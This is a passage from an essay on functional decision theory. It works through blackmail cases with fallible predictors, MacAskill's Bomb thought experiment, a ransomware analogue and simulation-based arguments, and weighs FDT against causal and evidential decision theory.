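Schwarz replies that Joyce didn't leave it completely open, and that FDT appears to break the first two conditions in Joyce's statement of the theorem. One of them is that an agent who supposes an act performs it within the supposition. When Fiona supposes that her procedure's output is "refuse", the probability that she refuses anything is 0.0009 if the blackmailer has an error rate of 0.09%, and zero if he is perfect. The difficulty doesn't arise in the original Newcomb's problem, where an agent whose output is "take one box" takes one box.

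The other condition requires that beliefs under a supposition still obey the laws of probability, so if you are certain of something, you must be certain of whatever it logically entails. Fiona presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic while she imagines a different output for her procedure. But the procedure's output is itself a mathematical fact. If elementary truths entail that the output is "pay", she can't stay certain of them while supposing that it is "refuse".

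A defender could avoid both problems by having Fiona suppose, as Schwarz suggests, that she is the kind of agent who refuses. But the theorem would then be about how she ranks the kinds of agent she could be, and Schwarz already agrees that people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. The defender would need a further argument to get from that ranking to what Fiona should do once she has received the letter.

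This does not show that refusing is wrong. Schwarz says that FDT doesn't need a representation theorem, and that he raises the matter only because Yudkowsky and Soares claim to have one. Without the theorem, FDT lacks the general foundation that they say it shares with CDT. They would have to rely on how well FDT performs in particular problems, which they already describe as their main argument.

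### Whose intuition?

Schwarz admits that the $1 case is "not much of an objection" to FDT. He thinks you would be insane not to pay, while Yudkowsky and Soares think you would be irrational to pay, and he says neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. The five-step argument illustrates this, because anyone who accepts premise 2 will find the case decisive, but someone who already follows FDT will see no reason to accept it.

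*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and proposes a way around it. In its example, a blackmailer demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret, and he makes the threat only because he predicts payment. Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself in advance to refuse if you can. The post suggests that FDT's supporters are studying which commitments to make, while decision theorists study which choices are rational. Both sides could then be right about Donald. He should have made himself unable to pay, but if he didn't, he should pay. This settlement would be fair if Yudkowsky and Soares accepted it, but they say that refusing is the rational choice for Fiona even though she has never bound herself to anything.

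In his exchange with Heighn, Schwarz bet that most people would share his intuitions about cases like blackmail and the transparent boxes. He added that intuitions can be wrong, but that a counterintuitive view needs better arguments than an intuitive one, and he said he knew of no good arguments for FDT's verdicts. Neither he nor his critics cite a survey that tests his prediction.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* quotes a joke by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog that you could count the academic decision theorists who accept FDT on one hand, even if that hand were missing four fingers. The post's author, who has published in the field, offers to be counted too. This suggests that few specialists accept FDT, but a joke is only indirect evidence, and Schwarz's bet was about people in general.

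Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such intuitions deserve much weight, because the intuitions change with how a problem is described. Their example is Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she agrees to pay $1,000 once they arrive, and the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy. A CDT or EDT agent would see nothing to gain by paying once she was safely in the city, so she can't honestly agree to pay, and the driver leaves her to die. Many people think it is rational to pay on arrival. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is exactly equivalent to leaving the $1,000 when both transparent boxes are full, yet some of those who would pay the driver would take both boxes.

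They concede that the hitchhiker story has moral overtones, since a hitchhiker who refused to pay would be betraying someone who saved her life. That may explain much of the difference. The story is also more favorable to FDT than blackmail is, because the hitchhiker who pays has got her life in return.

A commenter on Schwarz's post thought that framing could also favor FDT. Leaving $1,000 behind may sound right because the other box holds a million and we disapprove of greed. The commenter offered a replacement story. In Schwarz's version of it, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. Fred learns that she would have given him only $10 if she had expected FDT to recommend keeping the $9. FDT tells him to return the $9, because an FDT agent who returns it ends up with $11, while one who keeps it ends up with $10. But Fred already has the $20, and with only a few dollars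 at stake, it is hard to see why he should give any of it back.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes teaching the puzzle to undergraduates. After some discussion, many of those who favored taking one box agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both were transparent. This counts a little against his bet, since the transparent boxes were among the cases he bet on, though it is only an anecdote about one class. The students argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there. Schwarz finds this most convincing if you know in advance that you will face the problem, and a target who first hears of the blackmail when she opens the letter has had no such warning.

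## A blackmailer who sometimes guesses wrong: when FDT refuses and when it pays

Schwarz and his critics agree that FDT's advice depends on how often the blackmailer misjudges people, and a short formula shows how. Let *q*₁ be the chance that he threatens a given payer and *q*₀ the chance that he threatens a given refuser. A payer loses *r* whenever he threatens her, which comes to *q*₁*r* on average. A refuser loses *L* whenever he threatens her, which comes to *q*₀*L*. Refusing is therefore the better policy when

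*q*₀*L* < *q*₁*r*.

In other words, an agent following FDT refuses only if the blackmailer is more than *L*/*r* times as likely to threaten a payer as a refuser. For the woman whose messages could cost her $200,000, *L*/*r* is 200. Her blackmailer writes to every payer and to one refuser in a thousand, so he is 1,000 times as likely to threaten a payer, and under FDT she refuses. How common blackmail is makes no difference. If only one person in fifty ever attracts a blackmailer, *q*₁ and *q*₀ both shrink by the same factor, so their ratio is unchanged.

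The ratio of *q*₁ to *q*₀ also measures how strongly a letter indicates that its recipient is a payer. Someone who learns only that a woman has received a letter should multiply the odds that she is a payer by that ratio. FDT therefore recommends refusing only if a letter would be very strong evidence that its recipient pays when the demand is tiny compared with the threatened loss, but weak evidence is enough when the demand is nearly as large as the loss.

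A target needs to know how the blackmailer treats refusers like her, because his overall record can be misleading. Suppose only one person in 10,000 would refuse, and the blackmailer threatens everybody. He is right about 99.99% of people, but he threatens every refuser, so *q*₀ is 1 and FDT has a target pay him. Neal makes the same point about Newcomb's problem, and credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with pointing out that a predictor can be right nearly all the time without being good at predicting both kinds of chooser. Neal adds that you might be unusual for your category. A predictor could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still have no idea what a philosophy student who used to be a military intelligence officer would do.

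### Heighn's 90%

In his exchange with Schwarz, Heighn supposed that Donald loses 1 unit if he pays Stormy, 9 if he exposes her, and nothing if she doesn't blackmail him. Stormy predicts his response correctly with probability *p*, whether he would pay or expose her. If he would pay, she blackmails him with probability *p*, and he loses *p* on average. If he would expose her, she blackmails him only when she predicts wrongly, and he loses 9(1 − *p*) on average. The two losses are equal when *p* is 0.9.

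If Stormy is right 95% of the time, Donald loses 0.45 on average by refusing and 0.95 by paying, so FDT has him refuse. If she is right 80% of the time, he loses 1.8 by refusing and 0.8 by paying, so FDT has him pay. For any demand *r* and threatened loss *L*, FDT has him refuse when her accuracy *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *r*).

Heighn's Stormy sometimes threatens refusers and sometimes overlooks payers, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's fallible blackmailer only makes the first mistake. If a blackmailer overlooks some payers, paying costs less on average, so he has to be more accurate before refusing is better. The difference is negligible when the demand is tiny, but it matters in Soares and Fallenstein's virus case. Refusing stops being better there once the researcher is wrong about 40% of refusers if he errs equally often in both directions, but only at two-thirds if he never overlooks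 a payer.

| Case | Demand | Threatened loss | If he threatens every payer, refuse when he threatens fewer than | If he errs equally both ways, refuse when his accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The virus | $100 million | $150 million | 66.7% of refusers | 60% |
| Heighn's Donald | 1 | 9 | 11.1% of refusers | 90% |
| The woman's messages | $1,000 | $200,000 | 0.5% of refusers | 99.5% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% of refusers | 99.9% |
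| A $1 demand | $1 | $100,000 | 0.001% of refusers | 99.999% |

Taking one box in Newcomb's problem requires a much less accurate predictor than refusing in Mechanical Blackmail, although both problems involve the same two sums. Neal calculates that EDT favors taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and FDT has the same cut-off if the predictor works by modeling your decision procedure. The requirements differ because a one-boxer gives up $1,000 for a better chance at $1,000,000, while a refuser risks $1,000,000 to avoid paying $1,000. FDT therefore recommends taking one box with almost any such predictor that does better than chance, but it recommends refusing a small demand only when the blackmailer hardly ever threatens a refuser.

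### How small is small enough?

In a comment on Schwarz's post, James objected that FDT would have you pay a small enough demand. He compared two blackmailers who each threaten a $100,000 loss, one demanding $99,000 and the other $1. He thought you probably shouldn't pay the first and probably should pay the second, and he said FDT agrees and can calculate the amount above which you should refuse.

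If both blackmailers threaten every payer, FDT recommends refusing the $99,000 demand as long as the blackmailer making it threatens fewer than 99% of refusers, so you refuse even if he can barely tell refusers from payers. FDT recommends refusing the $1 demand only if the other blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in 100,000.

The formula shows that James's objection and Schwarz's reply are both correct. Under FDT, you pay at any fixed rate of mistakes if the demand is small enough, but you refuse any given demand, however small, if mistakes are rare enough.

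So Schwarz's counterexample still works, but only if the blackmailer is far better at judging people than any real one. That might weaken the intuition behind it. People who think you should obviously pay the $1 may be picturing an ordinary blackmailer, and FDT also recommends paying him. Schwarz could answer that he would still pay if he knew for certain that the blackmailer made only one mistake in a million, and James's arithmetic gives him no reason not to.

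The formula also implies that a blackmailer can get at most *q*₀*L*/*q*₁ from someone who follows FDT. The woman with the messages refuses to pay $1,000, but she would pay the same blackmailer $199, because refusing costs her $200 on average. If he threatened two refusers in a thousand instead of one, she would pay up to $400. His mistakes make her a more profitable target, so some blackmailers might be tempted to threaten people indiscriminately.

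James also wanted thought experiments like this one to be precise enough to turn into computer code. If a blackmailer doesn't always predict correctly, the code has to specify what he does instead and how often. James took "fallible" to mean that the blackmailer sometimes makes his threat without considering anything about the target. The refuser's position looks stranger if such a blackmailer is rare but always threatens indiscriminately.

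### One blackmailer in two thousand

Suppose one blackmailer in 2,000 is indiscriminate and the others are perfectly selective. Each target attracts one blackmailer, who demands $1,000 and threatens a loss of $1,000,000. The letters all look the same.

A payer always gets a letter, because both kinds of blackmailer write to her, so she loses $1,000. A refuser gets one only if her blackmailer is indiscriminate, so she has a 0.05% chance of losing $1,000,000, which is an average loss of $500. FDT therefore recommends refusing. Among 2,000 refusers, on average one gets a letter and loses $1,000,000, while 2,000 payers would lose $2,000,000 in total.

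But the one refuser who gets a letter can infer that her blackmailer is indiscriminate, because selective blackmailers never write to refusers. Nothing about her could have deterred him. Under FDT, people should pay blackmailers they know to be indiscriminate, so it seems that she should pay.

Under FDT she still refuses, because she can't apply that reasoning only to the letters for which it is true. Suppose she thinks, "I am a refuser, so this man is indiscriminate, so I will pay him." Then her decision procedure outputs "pay" whenever she receives a letter. The selective blackmailers foresee this and write to her as well. Of every 2,000 letters that go to people who reason this way, 1,999 come from selective blackmailers, so if she pays for this reason, her belief that the sender is indiscriminate is almost certainly false.

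Yudkowsky and Soares address a similar worry about Newcomb's problem. Fiona expects to take one box, so she is 99% sure that the opaque box contains the million, and the worry is that she should then take both. They answer that to imagine taking both, she has to imagine her procedure giving a different output, and in that hypothetical the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty.

This explains why paying would be a worse policy, but it doesn't answer the critic. If the refuser pays, she may have to give up her belief that the sender is indiscriminate, but being wrong about the sender wouldn't cost her any money. She would lose only $1,000 by paying, compared with $1,000,000 by refusing.

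Suppose she could tell the two kinds of letter apart because the indiscriminate blackmailers all used the same printed form. FDT would then have her pay anyone who sent the form and refuse anyone who wrote to her personally. No selective blackmailer would write, and she would lose $1,000 only one time in 2,000, or 50 cents on average. So nearly all of the $500 comes from her having to give both kinds of blackmailer the same answer.

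The number of selective blackmailers also affects her answer, even though none of them has written to her. If one blackmailer in 500 were indiscriminate, refusing would cost $2,000 on average, and FDT would have her pay. Suppose two lifelong refusers, one in each population, have just opened a letter. Each can infer that her blackmailer is indiscriminate, and each will lose $1,000 if she pays or $1,000,000 if she refuses. FDT has the first woman refuse and the second pay. A critic will find this absurd, because the selective blackmailers have nothing to do with either letter. A defender will say that they determine how much a policy of refusing is worth, and that each woman is choosing a policy.

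Under FDT, it doesn't matter whether a refuser's letter comes from an indiscriminate blackmailer or from a selective one who has made a mistake. If the selective blackmailers also wrongly threatened 0.04% of refusers, a refuser's total chance of getting a letter would be about 0.09%, the same as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, and Fiona would refuse for the same reason.

### What if she updates on the letter?

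An agent who updates on the letter considers only the scenarios in which it has arrived, so she pays, as CDT and EDT agents do. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about subjunctive dependence and still pay. She could agree that the selective blackmailers' predictions depend on her decision procedure but think that, once the letter has arrived, the blackmailers who might have left her alone no longer matter.

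*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* separates the question of whether to choose as you would have committed to choose before you saw anything from the question of which correlations to count when you work out what that commitment would have achieved. In the mixed population, the figures of 0.05% and 100% come from the correlations, but they bear on the choice only if she declines to update. So someone can reject FDT's answer without denying that the blackmailers' predictions depend on her.

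An updating agent might still have one reason to refuse. Neal argues that nobody could predict a person almost perfectly without simulating her thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulation would be conscious too, and someone facing the choice couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. He concludes that even CDT then recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, since her choice might be what causes the predictor to fill the box.

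The same reasoning applies to the 2,000 refusers. In 1,999 of the selective blackmailers' simulations, a woman reads a letter and refuses, and one real woman does the same. A refuser reading a letter should therefore be 99.95% sure that she is a simulation. If she is, her refusal spares the real woman a $1,000 demand. If she isn't, refusing costs her an extra $999,000. The average gain from refusing is therefore 0.9995 × $1,000 minus 0.0005 × $999,000, or $500. This equals the advantage of refusing under FDT, and a CDT agent can calculate it without supposing anything impossible.

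The argument has two weaknesses. It requires the reader to care what happens to the real woman even if she herself is only a simulation, and it requires her to expect already that she will refuse. If she expects to pay, real women read about half of the letters, because the selective blackmailers write to all the real payers too. On those odds, refusing would lose her about $499,000 on average, so she pays. CDT therefore supports whichever choice she expects to make. Neal also says that simulating a person's thoughts is beyond present technology and may never be possible, so the argument gives nobody a reason to refuse a human blackmailer.

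### Judging a target by her nationality

The selective blackmailers considered so far would have acted differently if the target's decision procedure had produced a different output. Real blackmailers are more likely to rely on what they can find out about a person from the outside. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that someone can predict your choice without reproducing anything like your reasoning. For example, if Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, the predictor might know only your nationality. Or it might know only how you have behaved in the past. MacAskill thinks the most natural reading of FDT treats such links as "mere statistical correlation", so an FDT agent would act as a CDT agent would in such cases.

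Suppose a blackmail victim loses 1 by paying and 9 by refusing, as Heighn assumes. Of 100 English people, 95 would pay, and of 100 Scots, 95 would refuse. The blackmailer threatens all the English and none of the Scots. He therefore threatens 95% of all payers and 5% of all refusers, which makes him 95% accurate about both payers and refusers. By Heighn's calculation, refusing is better.

But an Englishwoman gets a letter whether she would pay or not, because a different output from her procedure wouldn't have made her Scottish. For her, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are both 1, she loses 9 by refusing and 1 by paying, and on MacAskill's reading FDT has her pay. Refusers do lose less than payers on average, but only because most refusers are Scots. The formula must use the probabilities that would result from changing her output, which may differ greatly from those in the blackmailer's records.

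A commenter on Schwarz's post concluded that FDT can't treat a predictor as a black box. Unlike a CDT agent, an FDT agent has to know how the blackmailer makes his predictions and why they sometimes fail.

MacAskill means all this as an objection to FDT. In most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor would not model anyone's reasoning, so FDT would recommend taking both boxes. Yet he doubts that the appeal of taking one box ever depended on how the predictor worked. FDT looks less extreme about blackmail if it has people pay most of the blackmailers they could actually meet. But Yudkowsky and Soares advertise FDT as a theory whose followers thwart blackmailers, and blackmailers who base their predictions on nationality would collect from Fiona as easily as from Carl.

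Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, partly agreed. He thought FDT takes both boxes more often than one would like, but he wasn't sure anyone should want to take one box when the predictor's methods are so crude. He also suggested that the statistics might reflect a deeper link between people's choices. Suppose 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and it helps explain how they choose. If you are one of them, perhaps when you imagine choosing differently, you should imagine the others who grew up with it choosing differently too. Demski allowed that this might not change enough people's choices to alter the prediction.

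Whether FDT has her refuse depends on how much the blackmailer has to lose. Suppose that 10% of the English, including our Englishwoman, share a fairy tale that inclines them to pay. If her output were "refuse", theirs would be too, and the share of payers among the English would fall from 95% to 85%. If the blackmailer loses nine times his demand when someone refuses, he needs more than a 90% chance of payment. He would write to the English at 95% but not at 85%, so FDT has her refuse. If he loses only as much as he demands, he needs more than a 50% chance. He would write in either case, so FDT has her pay. Her answer would also depend on how many other people read the same story as a child.

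Past conduct is harder to classify than nationality. A blackmailer can look up how you responded to earlier threats without modeling how you think, which is why MacAskill counts it as a mere correlation. But in an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, Fiona, who wants to get fit but hates exercise, treats her decisions at different times as linked. She reasons that if she skips the gym this week, she will skip it next week for the same reasons, so she goes. If her decisions about blackmail are linked in the same way, then a blackmailer who reads her record is reading earlier outputs of the procedure she is using now, and FDT could recommend refusing. But she may remember paying last time. She would then have to imagine a past in which she refused, just as she already has to imagine that no letter came.

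Reputation matters to a CDT agent too, but only because it affects future blackmailers. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing costs $999,000 more than paying. To make up for that, a refusal would have to save the agent from at least 999 later demands of $1,000 each. But Schwarz stipulates that the agent will never be in a similar situation again, so there are no later demands to prevent.

### Being unsure whether the link is real

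No obvious point separates a blackmailer who relies on a correlation from one who models the target. MacAskill imagines a physical process that begins as a simple cause of people's choices and becomes more complicated in small steps until it amounts to a predictor. FDT's advice would have to change at some step, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make such a difference to what someone should do.

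Demski replied that every theory based on expected utility has switches like this. If one option is worth 0.999 and another 1, a tiny change can reverse which is better. That is true, but the options in his example are almost equally good when the switch happens, and in blackmail they may not be. If a process either counts as a model of Fiona or doesn't, her expected loss from refusing drops from $1,000,000 to perhaps $900 at the step where it begins to count.

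In 2026 a published decision theorist proposed a variant, "pragmatic FDT", that avoids a sudden drop of this kind. The agent proceeds in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how well she would do by following it.
2. She looks for things in the world that probably compute the same function as her own decision process, such as a blackmailer's model of her.
3. For each one, she finds the policy that would be best if her choice also settled what that other process does. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real. For the rest of the probability, she assumes that the world ignores her choice, as it would under CDT.
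4. She adopts the best of these policies if it beats what CDT recommends. Otherwise she follows CDT.

Suppose that in Mechanical Blackmail an FDT agent gives probability *w* to the blackmailer having a perfect model of her. If he has one, he sends no letter if she would refuse. If he doesn't, assume he sends the letter whatever she would do. Refusing then costs (1 − *w*) × $1,000,000 on average, and paying costs $1,000, so she refuses only if she is more than 99.9% sure that he has a perfect model. If a blackmailer with a model would still threaten 0.09% of refusers by mistake, she has to be about 99.99% sure that he has one. With Heighn's losses and a perfect model, she would need to be only about 89% sure.

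Her doubt about the link has the same effect as a share of indiscriminate blackmailers. For example, a 0.05% chance that this blackmailer isn't modeling her adds as much to her expected loss as having 0.05% of blackmailers write to everyone. Because the expected loss from refusing now falls gradually as she becomes surer of the link, she switches between refusing and paying only where their expected losses are equal. Pragmatic FDT's switches are therefore as harmless as the ones Demski described.

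MacAskill also objects that there may be no fact for *w* to be the probability of. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. He thinks whether it is doing the same sums as ours depends entirely on how we read the minus sign. Pragmatic FDT counts the two calculators as matching because relabeling turns one set of answers into the other. The agent needs only a match that she can find, test and use. That seems enough when the blackmailer runs a copy of her, but it leaves a great deal to her judgment when he is merely perceptive.

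If the blackmailer goes only by nationality, a follower of pragmatic FDT sees that her choice has no effect on his prediction, so she pays. If he is a shrewd judge of character, her reasoning has some link to his hunch, but she can rarely be 99.9% sure of it, so she usually pays. If he simulates her reliably, she refuses. If she were clever enough to tell whether she was inside the simulation, her best policy would be to refuse there and pay in real life. A blackmailer who relied on the simulation would then leave her alone, and an indiscriminate one would get only $1,000.

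The proposal recommends checking a predictor's record and running randomized trials to find out whether he is really tracking people's decisions, which would expose someone who was relying on a trait like nationality. This takes a lot of data when the demand is small. Suppose a target starts out thinking that every rate of mistaken threats is equally likely. To get her estimate of the rate below 0.1%, she would need to know of about 1,000 refusers whom this blackmailer had considered threatening, all of whom he left alone. For the $1 demand, she would need about 100,000. A target who receives her first blackmail letter has nowhere near this much data, so pragmatic FDT would almost always have her pay.

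## A note that says the bomb is there: MacAskill's Bomb and its ransomware version

Real targets rarely know enough about a blackmailer to be 99.9% sure how he makes his predictions. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill removes that doubt with a case he calls Bomb. You face two open boxes and must take one. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a live bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to predict which box you would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she put nothing there, so you could have taken it for free. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. In a note, she explains that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You have a happy life, you are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever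 predict your actions again.

Under CDT and EDT you pay the $100 and take Right. Under FDT you take Left, because if your procedure's output were "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have chosen Left too, and there would be no bomb and no fee. The arithmetic is the same as for blackmail, with a $100 demand and death as the threatened loss. Someone who would take Left runs a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning, so under FDT she takes Right only if she would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid that death, which is roughly a trillion years of the world economy's current output.

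MacAskill thinks this is much harder to accept than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

He also thinks it violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle that any plausible decision theory should respect. Under this principle, if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most utility. In Bomb, you know the bomb is in Left, so you know that taking Left means death and taking Right means losing $100. The principle therefore requires taking Right.

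Guaranteed Payoffs is narrower than the premise behind Schwarz's $1 case, that a target should compare only the outcomes still open to her. It doesn't apply when you are unsure of something that matters. An EDT agent who takes one box in the original Newcomb's problem doesn't violate it, because she can't see into the opaque box. An FDT agent violates it in Bomb, in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and whenever she refuses a threat that she knows the blackmailer will carry out.

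MacAskill gives two replies to the objection that nobody should ever be completely certain of a fact about the world. He says that you are certain of whatever counts as your evidence, and that he could restate the principle for near-certainty. The second reply seems enough, because taking Left to save $100 would still look terrible if you were only 99% sure that the bomb was there.

Defenders of FDT mostly reject Guaranteed Payoffs itself. In a forum thread called *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, an AI alignment researcher objects that the principle rules out a wide class of desirable behavior. One example is paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Once the hitchhiker is safely in the city, she is certain that paying will cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep the money.

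A MIRI employee commenting on MacAskill's essay gives another. A good predictor offers to bet $2 of her money against $1 of yours on a fair coin. Nothing forces either of you to pay, but if you win, she pays only if she predicts that you would have paid after losing. If you lose, Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to keep your dollar. But people who would keep it never collect when they win, so they gain nothing from the bet, while people who would pay gain 50 cents on average.

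Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that the hitchhiker shouldn't pay. If you think she should, you can't use the principle to argue against taking Left, and you need another reason for taking Right. MacAskill can accept the implication and say that the hitchhiker has a useful disposition but acts irrationally when she pays.

Demski, whose comments on a draft appear beneath the essay, would keep the principle only for cases with no uncertainty at the start. He points out that Bomb begins with uncertainty, because the predictor can make mistakes. If she couldn't, nobody would ever see the bomb and take Left. He compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds in his favor, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. The MIRI employee compares FDT's critics to people who hear of a plane crash and call the passengers morons for boarding.

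Neither comparison quite fits. The gambler placed his bet before the dice fell, and the passengers boarded before anyone knew that the plane would crash. The person in Bomb learns about the bomb before she chooses, and can still take Right. She is more like a passenger who sees before boarding that the plane has lost a wing. The coin bet is a better analogy because the loser decides whether to pay after the coin has landed, though she would lose only a dollar.

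In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) describes taking Left in Bomb as setting yourself on fire for no benefit. FDT's supporters have told him this is unfair, because being disposed to take Left does benefit you. He replies that by the time you act, you know exactly what will happen if you take Left, and none of it benefits you.

He adds a case of his own, in which everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate simulates you to find out whether you would painfully cut off your own leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. She wakes you only if she predicts that you would. Thirty years have now passed since you woke. Under FDT you cut off your leg, although you are already awake and will stay awake whatever you do.

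A defender has more to say about the leg than about the bomb. The sleeper has had thirty years of life that she probably wouldn't have had if she were someone who would keep her leg. She has benefited from her disposition, like the person who leaves $1,000 behind and goes home with a million. The person who takes Left after seeing the bomb has gained nothing from her disposition, because the predictor misjudged her, just as the blackmailer misjudged the refuser who got his letter.

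### What Bomb adds to blackmail, and what it leaves out

Schwarz stipulated that his target would never face a similar situation again. MacAskill goes further and removes everyone else from the universe, so taking Left can't deter anyone or set an example. The predictor can't relent either, because she is dead and the bomb is already in the box.

But Bomb has no blackmailer either. Nobody collects the $100, and the predictor has no stake in whether you pay. Much of FDT's appeal in blackmail cases is that its followers deprive extortionists of income, whereas taking Left only saves you $100.

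The stakes are also far more lopsided. One commenter on MacAskill's essay suspects that they cause most of our horror at Left. The commenter thinks most people would refuse to press a button that gave them $100 but had a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning them to death, even though driving to the shops is vastly more dangerous. If we are this bad at thinking about tiny chances of horrible deaths, our horror at Left may be weak evidence against FDT. The commenter would replace the bomb with a $1,000 fine.

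That is a fair test, and FDT looks less outrageous in it. A note says that taking Left carries a $1,000 fine, while taking Right costs $100. FDT has you take Left and pay the fine. It still seems wrong to pay $1,000 when you could pay $100, and Guaranteed Payoffs still forbids it. The button case also differs from Bomb in an important way, because you don't know whether the button will kill you when you press it.

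Another commenter, who would take Right, points out that if you see the bomb and mean to take Left, you are more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to be her one mistake in a trillion trillion. If you had previously thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that she put bombs in Left regardless of her predictions, that possibility would now be a million trillion times as likely as a mistaken prediction.

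FDT counts this doubt from the start, just as it counts a small share of indiscriminate blackmailers. If you value your life at $10 million, FDT recommends Left only if the chance that she places bombs regardless is below one in 100,000. Hardly anyone could be that sure about a stranger who died long ago, so a follower of FDT who found these boxes in real life should probably take Right. MacAskill objects to what FDT recommends if you have no such doubts.

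### Bomb as a ransomware attack

Bomb is a counterexample to FDT only if the predictor simulated you finding the bomb and the note, then left both if the simulated you took Right and neither if it took Left. If she had instead simulated you finding two empty boxes, the simulated you would have taken Left, because Left was free. She would then have predicted Left, so a bomb in Left could only mean that she had made a mistake. What you do on seeing the bomb would have had no effect on her prediction, so even under FDT you would take Right.

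That makes her a counterfactual predictor, like a selective blackmailer. The decision theorist who proposed pragmatic FDT in 2026 used this similarity to turn Bomb into a ransomware attack:

| Bomb | Ransomware |
|---|---|
| The predictor foresees Right, so she leaves a bomb and a note | The extortionist foresees payment, so he encrypts the company's data and leaves a note |
| The predictor foresees Left, so she leaves neither | The extortionist foresees refusal, so he doesn't bother |
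| You take Right and lose $100 | The company pays $100 and recovers its data |
| You take Left and burn | The company refuses and takes a large loss |

The ransomware version adds only that a refusal also hurts the extortionist, who has wasted a hack and may attract bad publicity and the police. He therefore has a reason to leave refusers alone, whereas MacAskill's predictor has no reason for what it does. A CDT company pays, while an FDT company refuses and, in all but one case in a trillion trillion, never hears from him. In the remaining case, it loses its data by following a policy that works in every other case.

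The decision theorist argues that this is how games normally work. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Responders reject lopsided offers, even though a small share is better than nothing, so proposers learn to make fairer ones. A responder who rejects an insulting offer loses money that day, but her willingness to do so gets her better offers.

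On this view, FDT's critics judge only the course of events in which the company has already lost its data, while its defenders judge the policy. The decision theorist doesn't think the word "rational" settles which of them is right, and sees their dispute as a case of one of the oldest questions in game theory, whether to honor a commitment that no longer benefits whoever made it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* quotes a similar diagnosis from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of the academic lack of interest in such theories to a semantic disagreement about what decision theory is for.

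The ransomware version makes refusal easier to understand but no easier to justify, because the target still faces the same choice. The extortionist's costs explain why he is selective about his victims, but they don't reduce what the company loses by refusing.

Game theory doesn't favor the defenders either. Game theorists often require that each step of a plan would still be worth taking if play reached it. Paying after the attack passes this test, but refusing doesn't. Demski himself connects this requirement to Bomb, saying that FDT recommends the best strategy for the game as a whole, while CDT's recommendation is what you get if you also require the best move at every point within it. Both sides can therefore state their view in game theory's terms, so someone who doubted that you should take Left has no new reason to take it.

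Refusal may also appeal to people because they resent the extortionist. People who reject an insulting split may be angry, and a company may want to see its attacker lose. Schwarz notes that if Donald were so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than submit, refusing would be rational for him under CDT. Nobody could feel that way about the predictor in Bomb, who is dead and wanted nothing. If you side with the company but would take Right in Bomb, you may be reacting to the extortionist rather than to the policy.

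Real ransomware gangs are also much less accurate. If the company would lose $1,000,000 and the ransom is $100, then under FDT it should refuse only if the gang attacks fewer than one in 10,000 companies that would refuse.

### Could you be the simulation?

Some defenders argue that the person reading the note knows less than MacAskill supposes. The predictor ran a simulation of you, and the simulated you also saw a bomb and a note. You may be that simulation, in which case taking Left burns nobody and saves the real you $100. One commenter on MacAskill's essay concludes that you should take Left because, on the stated odds, you are almost certainly a simulation.

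This is also what dxu suggests about Schwarz's blackmail case. In a passage that a reader copied onto Schwarz's blog, dxu adds that your decision determines whether you are the real you or a hypothetical one. You are almost certainly real if you pay, but if you refuse, you are probably a version of yourself who never comes to exist.

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, puts the idea more carefully. If someone simulates us to predict what we will do, we can't be sure whether we are in the simulation, because a simulation that knew it was one would be useless for prediction. This uncertainty makes an agent reason in a "more updateless" way, so people who reject FDT can use the argument too. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* reaches a similar view of EDT, finding that this kind of uncertainty "seems to do the trick".

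If the woman whose messages could cost her $200,000 updates on the letter, the possibility that she is a simulation supports whichever choice she already expects to make, as it did in Neal's version of the argument. Suppose the blackmailer runs one conscious simulation of her, and she cares about the real woman's money as much as her own. Refusing saves $1,000 if she is the simulation and costs an extra $199,000 if she is real, so she needs odds of more than 199 to 1 that she is simulated to justify refusing. If she expects to refuse, the odds are 1,000 to 1, so she refuses. If she expects to pay, the odds are even, so she pays. A woman who expects to pay would still pay if the blackmailer ran a hundred simulations. She would be more likely to be one of them, but each would have only about a hundredth of the influence on his prediction.

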